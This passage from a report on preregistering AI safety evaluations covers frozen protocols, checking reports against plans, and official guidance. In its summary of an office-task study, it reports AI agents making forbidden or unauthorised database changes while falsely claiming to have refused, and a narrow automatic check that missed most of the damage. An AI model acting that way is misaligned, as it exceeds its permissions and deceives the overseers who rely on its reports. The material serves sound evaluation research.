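The developer then looks through the questions the model got right and finds three whose wording gives away the answer. It drops them, which leaves 38 correct answers out of 97, or 39.2%. The interval's upper bound is now 48.9%, and the model is cleared.

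But the developer checked only the correct answers. If faults are equally common among the 59 questions the model got wrong, the developer should remove about four of those too. The score would then be 38 out of 93, with an upper limit of 50.9%, and the model would need the safeguards after all.

The invented protocol had a rule for missing answers but none for faulty questions. It could have included this one:

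Two biologists who have not seen the model's answers review all 100 questions. They remove a question only if both judge it faulty. The report gives the score with and without the removed questions. If the two scores lead to different decisions, the developer adds the safeguards.

Without such a rule, the evaluator should at least report both scores. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a study of AI monitors that judge whether a task has succeeded, reported both when its locked script counted some cases that its general rule excluded. Readers can then see that the verdict depends on three questions. The rule's final sentence is still useful, because without it the developer could publish both scores and act on the one it preferred.

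### A frozen plan in practice

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows how strict rules about changing the plan work in practice. The study tested whether AI agents damage a company's records while doing office tasks. Nine models attempted 20 tasks, usually eight or 16 times each, and a program compared the database before and after every run.

Khurdi used four of the models to develop the test. He then froze the tasks, the calculations and the harness (the software that runs the test) before contacting three "held-out" models, which he had reserved for the confirmatory part. The plan had four safeguards against convenient changes:

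- Khurdi could not use a held-out model to find or fix bugs.
- If he repaired the harness after a held-out model had run, that model lost its held-out status, and that part of the study had to restart on a fresh model.
- He named a replacement model in advance, so he couldn't pick a convenient one later.
- Results from frontier models would count as exploratory, whatever they showed.

He also committed from the start to 32 runs of the main task for the two larger held-out models. If he had added runs only when a result looked too uncertain, the amount of data he collected would have depended on the results.

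Khurdi had hoped to show that agents in general make forbidden changes while stating that they have refused. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 12 of 16 runs during development. The two larger held-out models did damage in 16 runs but claimed to have refused in only one of them, so Khurdi dropped the general claim, as his registered rule required.

The plan required him to rerun any combination of model and task in which more than 20% of runs ended in errors. Two combinations in the confirmatory part exceeded that limit, one with 56% errors, but he kept both instead of rerunning them. He disclosed this and calculated his main statistic, the chance that a single run misses a problem, with them (57.5%) and without them (62.5%). He argues that keeping them was the cautious choice because it made his finding look weaker, but reporting both figures doesn't replace the required rerun.

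The plan's wording was also ambiguous. Khurdi had predicted that the "pooled" chance of a miss would be above 50%, but "pooled" could be read in two ways. The chance was 57.5% if each combination of model and task counted equally, but 49.4% if combinations with more damage counted for more. He reported both figures and said that the second would fail his test. Either way, he had fewer combinations than his registered minimum of eight, so he treated the result as descriptive. He could have reached eight by adding weaker models, which do damage on more tasks, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the minimum.

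A developer testing Model M for release can't copy all of this. It has no second Model M to restart on after a repair, though it could restart with unused questions. It also can't treat the frontier model as secondary. Khurdi dated the plan with a Git tag, which gives outsiders weaker evidence than a registry's record.

### How to check a report

A reader with access to the plan and the report can compare them in six steps.

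| Step | Possible mismatch | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the registration | There is no link, or it leads to the evaluator's own website | The evaluator wrote the plan after the test | A government institute holds the plan in confidence |
| 2. Compare the dates | The first run came before the plan | The evaluator already knew the score | The early runs were pilots on older models |
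| 3. Match the model versions | The report names a different checkpoint | The evaluator tried several and picked one | The developer changed its release candidate, or a product name replaced a code name |
| 4. Count the tests | The report has more or fewer tests than the plan | The evaluator hid a bad result or added a flattering one | Access ended early, or a result was too dangerous to publish |
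| 5. Compare the rules | The cut-off, grader or exclusions differ | The change rescued the preferred verdict | The plan was ambiguous or impossible to follow |
| 6. Read the deviation log | The log omits a change that the reader has found | The evaluator concealed it | The evaluator kept poor records |

At step 1, readers shouldn't rely on the word "preregistered". *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* states that it uses the word for dated or hash-locked files that the researchers kept themselves. The guide *Preregistration* advises against self-hosted plans.

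A late date is less troubling if the evaluator explains it. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of how to train AI agents, froze its plan after an early stage but before the remaining 13 training runs. Two independent services timestamped the plan's hash. Readers can therefore treat those 13 runs as planned in advance and be more cautious about the earlier stage.

The count at step 4 often reveals differences from the plan. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes a review of 459 preregistered studies, more than half of which had added or left out hypotheses. For an AI test, the reader should also count models, prompts and benchmarks. If the rules differ at step 5, the reader should work out the verdict under the registered rule wherever the report gives enough numbers, because a changed rule matters much more if it reverses the verdict.

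A numbered log makes step 6 easier because gaps are visible. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI models that grade essays, numbers its decisions and marks which ones came after registration. It leaves out entries about matters such as licensing and lists the numbers it omitted. Entries 27 and 28 fall within an omitted range but also appear in the log as extra analyses, probably by mistake. A reader could not have noticed this without the numbers. *Luck Is Not Skill* has poor records but no apparent concealment. Its researchers admit they did not log all their later changes at the time, and that some runs used different hardware from the plan.

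Few people check a final report against its plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The work is slow, as the COMPare team found, so Cummins and colleagues have built a free tool to help. It finds matching passages in a plan and a paper, then uses a language model to judge whether they agree. The user chooses what to compare and can read the original passages beside each judgement. The tool can run entirely on the user's own computer, which would suit an institute holding a confidential protocol. Its makers are still measuring its accuracy, and comparing two documents cannot reveal a test that both leave out.

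### Whether a fixed plan makes testers miss surprises

Critics object that evaluators who follow a fixed plan will look only for dangers they already expect. The office simulation in Khurdi's study came with an automatic check that had this problem, because it looked only at the parts of the database that the task was supposed to affect. On the main task, the three held-out models did damage in 20 runs, and the built-in check scored 18 of those as successes because the damage was in other parts of the database. Khurdi caught the damage because his registered method compared the whole database. A fixed plan can therefore find unexpected harm if it measures broadly, though no plan covers everything.

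Carro and colleagues reply that registration only shows which decisions evaluators made in advance and doesn't restrict what they may do. That answers the objection in principle, but an evaluator with a week of access could spend all of it on the registered tests and have no time to explore. A better arrangement is to register a small set of tests that the evaluator must complete and report, reserve time for exploration, and label the exploratory results.

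Labelling a finding exploratory should affect how confidently the evaluator states it, but shouldn't affect whether the developer responds to it. In Khurdi's exploratory runs, Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorised changes in five of 32 attempts at the main task. A company about to give that model access to its records should act on this result, even though it doesn't count towards the study's confirmatory claims. But a developer shouldn't use exploratory runs that find nothing to overturn a worrying registered result.

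This one-sided rule will produce false alarms, because a team that explores for long enough will probably find something alarming by chance. The developer can add temporary safeguards while the evaluator registers a new test of that finding, with fresh questions. If the new test doesn't confirm the finding, the developer can remove the safeguards.

All this takes time, which is scarce before a release. The 100-question protocol gives engineers five working days to find a good prompt, which would use up a week of access. An evaluator with one week might register two days for the prompt search and one for the final test, leaving two for exploration and repairs. The shorter search could miss some of what the model can do, and the evaluator should say so in the report.

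Writing the plan need not take any time from that week. Willroth and Atherton suggest that laboratories register standard procedures for their routine decisions. An AI evaluator could do the same for crashes, refusals and faulty questions, then add only the model, the cut-off and the schedule when a developer offers access. Logging each change takes a few minutes if the team does it as it goes. A retest after an alarm is the most demanding part, since it needs more sealed questions and more access, and may delay the release.

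## Who has registered evaluations and who supports requiring it

An evaluator that expects only a week with a model can write most of its plan beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it already did this, but its plans are internal, so outsiders can't compare them with its results. The public registrations with the clearest dates come from academics and one large biology trial, and they concern models that companies had already released. Many organisations describe registration as good practice, but few have included it in the steps they ask evaluators to follow.

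### The UK institute's internal plans

In its 2024 post, the AI Security Institute says outside testers are often short of time because a release is close, so its staff design each evaluation and draft reports of the results in advance. They review and approve both before they start setting up the model. The institute says this amounts to preregistration.

The plan covers the test's background and the risk that prompted it, along with the tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis. It gives rules for elicitation, which is how staff will search for good prompts and tools once they have access to the model. The plan also describes the overall form of the results, including the headline statements the institute expects to make. It leaves out the final prompts and settings, which staff choose after they get the model.

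This leaves room to search for good prompts, but the post doesn't mention an outside holder or a public date. The institute's stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, reduce the work during testing, and leave time for feedback from research directors and external advisers. These aims concern running the test well rather than letting outsiders check it. The external advisers provide some independence, since they may notice if the final report departs from the plan they saw.

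Drafting the headlines early makes it harder to drop a result, but it can also bias how staff interpret the results. Staff who have already written "the model gives novices little help" may interpret an ambiguous result as support for that headline.

### What developers and other evaluators have disclosed

The most systematic evidence on developers comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025. They used STREAM to grade the chemical and biological benchmarks in the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers graded separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment.

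At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria counted. No report met the criterion on decision rules, even partly, because none gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions about the model's capabilities. Without knowing a company's decision rule, readers couldn't ask whether the company had registered it.

The companies may still have had private rules, and OpenAI does set indicative scores before some tests. The companies could not have followed STREAM, which came out after all three reports, and they may have disclosed more since. McCaslin helped write STREAM, and the three graders acknowledge that applying it took some subjective judgement. But the graders chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so other reports from that spring were unlikely to have scored much better.

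Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no rule for ruling out a dangerous capability and compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Even so, if the company had registered "clearly below expert performance" as its condition for ruling out a dangerous capability, Gemini would not have met it on any of the six tests.

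METR published an *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* in 2024, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators of AI agents to it. The example can help testers write a plan, but it doesn't commit METR to any particular analysis of a particular model. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, calls for more rigour in *We need a Science of Evals* but doesn't register a plan there. It argues that companies' safety policies depend on evaluations, that future laws might link risk thresholds to specific tests, and that a decision not to release a model could be expensive. These are also good reasons to fix the rules of an evaluation in advance.

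| Organisation | What it has disclosed | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Plans that staff approve before setting up the model | Description of an internal plan |
| US government | Draft guidance on benchmarks; the cyber threshold is classified | Public guidance, secret threshold |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, mostly in words; says it cannot yet specify the deciding evaluations in detail | Public policy |
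| OpenAI | Capability thresholds in words; indicative scores before some tests | Public policy, with private scores |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels in words; alert thresholds for early-warning tests | Public policy |
| METR | An example protocol for testing agents | Public template |
| Apollo Research | An argument for more rigorous methods | General support |

### A registered trial with 153 novices

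Human uplift trials borrow their methods from medicine and psychology, where researchers are used to registering their plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which examined whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that models the production of a virus. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

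Hong and colleagues registered their trial on AsPredicted (entry 235922) before the participants began. They registered a separate statistical analysis plan (entry 249463) after the trial started, but before they learned which participants had used AI. The 153 participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The control group could use the internet but not AI. The other group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

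The registered primary outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other results looked more favourable to AI. Among participants who completed the programme as planned, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference (P = 0.025). When Hong and colleagues counted everyone, the difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). A team with no registered outcome could have led with the result among completers and announced that AI significantly helps novices, or led with the three-task result if it wanted reassurance. Hong and colleagues had named the three-task outcome in advance, so readers know to treat it as the main result.

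They also labelled a later analysis as post hoc. It pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit.

The registration also covered how participants were assigned to groups. An independent statistician assigned them using random numbers from a public service run by NIST, the US standards institute, and the team had registered the times from which it would take the numbers. This meant nobody could generate several random splits and keep the one that put the most able people in the preferred group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

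The team changed several criteria. On the second day, it let participants who had narrowly failed a pipetting exercise move on, because few were passing. Before anyone submitted a DNA sample, it lowered the required yield from 5 micrograms to 1 to match the capacity of the purification kits. After the trial ended, but before unblinding, it changed the cut-off for success in virus production. This last change deserves the most scrutiny because virus production was part of the primary outcome. Blinding made it hard for the team to favour either group, but the new cut-off could still affect how many people passed overall.

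Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help, even though the trial was registered. Researchers also have not settled how much help to a novice would be meaningful, so the trial had no agreed safety threshold to test against.

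Outsiders had another reason to want a dated plan, because one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the kind of models under test. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although funders had no authority over the design. If the board had refused, the public might never have learned of the trial, because AsPredicted entries can stay private. Luca Righetti, a senior author, works at METR and also helped grade the three model reports, so the trial and the grading are not entirely independent evidence of a growing norm.

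*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. Its 33 guidelines ask researchers first to disclose whether they registered, and then to share the registration. At the next level, an independent party, such as a journal or auditor, confirms that the registration was complete and dated before data collection. The biology trial apparently would not meet that level because its analysis plan came after the trial started, although blinding gave much of the same protection.

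Kelly and colleagues also set a stricter cut-off for statistical significance for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The favourable result for growing cells would not meet that cut-off. Their guidelines have no official force, but they address the weakness seen in medical registries, where few people check whether a registration is adequate.

### Registered academic tests

Academics have registered or locked their plans for several automated tests of released models, including the p-hacking study, the physics-literacy study and Khurdi's office tasks. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) is another example. It compares how often simulated groups of AI models and 100 recorded groups of people ended in full agreement.

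The answer for the human groups depended heavily on the definition of agreement:

| How the researchers counted agreement | Human groups in full agreement | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's default, which carries earlier answers forward | 24.0% | 100 |
| Only answers that members actually submitted | 52.0% | 98 |
| Only members who posted a message | 57.0% | 100 |
| Only groups in which every member posted | 51.1% | 45 |

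The main comparison with the AI groups uses the last definition, which the researchers label a sensitivity estimate made after unblinding, not a preregistered result. This departure is serious because the choice of definition can more than double the human rate. But the researchers disclosed it and reported all four figures. The change also probably made it harder to show that AI groups agree too often, since it gave a much higher human rate than the default.

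These studies differ from a developer's safety tests because anyone with access to the same models can try to repeat them, and no company was waiting for the results before a launch. They show that a small team can register a detailed plan for an automated test, but not whether a developer would keep to such a plan when a bad result would delay a product.

Research about evaluations can also be preregistered. *Evaluation Cards* drew on a preregistered review that began with 748 papers and kept 52, from which two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations. This was a literature review, so counting it as a registered model test would make the practice look more common than it is.

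### What official guidance asks for

The International Network gives registration its clearest official endorsement. In the glossary of its July 2026 guidance, it says registration is "considered best practice" in AI evaluation. Its definition closely follows the UK institute's wording from two years earlier, and an evaluator could satisfy either definition with an internal document that no outsider dates or reads.

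The main text recommends that evaluators decide on their purpose and define what they are measuring in advance, then document each change to their prompts and settings, but it doesn't recommend registration. The guidance covers only automated tests of models, and leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies and most of the problems specific to testing agents. These kinds of tests are among those developers rely on most when they judge catastrophic risks.

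The network built its guidance on a US draft. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI, which is part of NIST, organised its voluntary recommendations around choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which ones the draft had missed.

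Canada's AI safety institute has concentrated on what evaluators should disclose. It asks them to report the test's purpose, the methods, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by the Canadian innovation ministry (ISED). Evaluators can supply all of this after they know the score, so the advice doesn't require pre-registration. It would still help anyone designing a registry, because it separates what evaluators can tell the public from what they should share only with trusted bodies or the developer.

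France's institute comes closer to asking for a decision rule. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to start by settling who will use the findings, for which decision, and which findings would change what those people do. An evaluator who wrote down those answers and deposited them somewhere would have registered the part of the plan that most model reports leave out.

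### Evaluation Cards and the Delphi survey

*Evaluation Cards* lists "development and design preregistration" among the things evaluators should report about a test's design, but the cards themselves have no field for commitments made before a run. The researchers left those commitments to separate registration systems because they thought that asking evaluators to fill in unpublished details would discourage them from using the cards.

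This is a reasonable choice for a tool that collects existing results automatically, but it means a card can look complete without showing when the evaluator chose the scoring rule. A simple link from each card to a registered plan would solve most of this problem, and the approach allows for one.

Evals-Consensus, an initiative to agree on evaluation practices, has used the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions, see the group's answers, and then answer again. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described the project itself as "functionally a pre-registered protocol". AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the project had published its first guidance after a public consultation, with a supporting statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world. The digest welcomed the result, but it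 is not neutral on the subject, because one of its contributors, Wout Schellaert, is also an author of PREP-Eval.

In a two-round Delphi survey in 2026, 121 participants from four groups considered 32 evaluation practices. According to a summary of the results, they reached consensus on 27 practices, but not on preregistering design plans. The groups disagreed about externally verifiable checks before a run.

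A practice can fall short of consensus in a Delphi survey even if most participants favour it, because these surveys usually require much more than a bare majority. Still, the result suggests that compulsory registration would meet more resistance than rules on ordinary reporting. Participants may have split over outside checks because evaluators would bear most of the burden, while regulators and readers would get most of the benefit.

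### The cost objection

The practical case against compulsory registration is that evaluators already have too many forms to fill in. *Evaluation Cards* argues that checklists and similar documents demand a lot of attention, duplicate work across teams, and scatter information where nobody can compare it. Developers would have to enter the same details in both a registry and a model report.

The researchers' own data suggest that effort isn't the only obstacle. They gathered more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompting setting. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none. Some details may be missing because the project relied on existing databases,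 but a developer knows its own settings and could copy them into a report in minutes.

The same data strengthen the argument for registering important tests. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have no second result for comparison. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

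Small evaluators have more reason than large developers to object to a registration requirement. The International Network expects outside testers to be short of money and staff, but it does not say which of its recommended steps they should prioritise. Kelly and colleagues' independent check would add to the cost, since somebody has to read each plan and confirm its date. A rule that only well-funded organisations could follow might reduce the number of independent tests, and better paperwork would not make up for that loss.

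The UK institute's experience suggests instead that planning early can save time during testing. It began doing so because testing periods were so short, partly to leave as little work as possible for when staff had the model. The work still has to be done, but staff can do it before anyone is waiting for an answer. This saves the most time when an evaluator can reuse a plan for similar tests on many models, and much less when a team is inventing a new test for a single model.

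Planning also has benefits that don't depend on an outside reader. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the online version of Carro and colleagues' protocol, presents registration partly as a way to make teams take the early stages seriously instead of rushing into data collection. A team that has to write down its main measure may discover that it hasn't agreed on one. But an internal deadline could do the same, so this argument supports planning more than a registry.

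The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A developer that knew exactly which benchmark and cut-off would count could train a model to do well on that benchmark without making it any safer. Registering each test separately avoids some of these problems, because evaluators only have to settle the method for a test before they run it and can change their methods between models.

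How much registration adds to a study's workload also varies widely. The biology trial had nearly 24,000 scheduled participant-hours of laboratory work, so the time its team spent on two AsPredicted entries was trivial by comparison. For a benchmark that runs in a few minutes, writing the plan could take longer than the test. But running time is a poor guide to whether a plan is worthwhile, because a developer could release a dangerous model based on a test that takes minutes.

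The Canadian institute suggests that evaluators should disclose more when a system poses greater risks, and the same principle could apply to registration. A researcher comparing two chatbots' writing styles might register nothing. For the 100-question test, the developer could start by registering a single line that names Model M, the cut-off of 50 correct answers and the extra safeguards. That would take a few minutes and prevent the developer from moving the cut-off afterwards. The developer could still change the prompts, exclusions and grading, however, and the evidence from economics suggests that such a brief registration may change little. A developer that wants outsiders to rely on the result would need to register the whole protocol.
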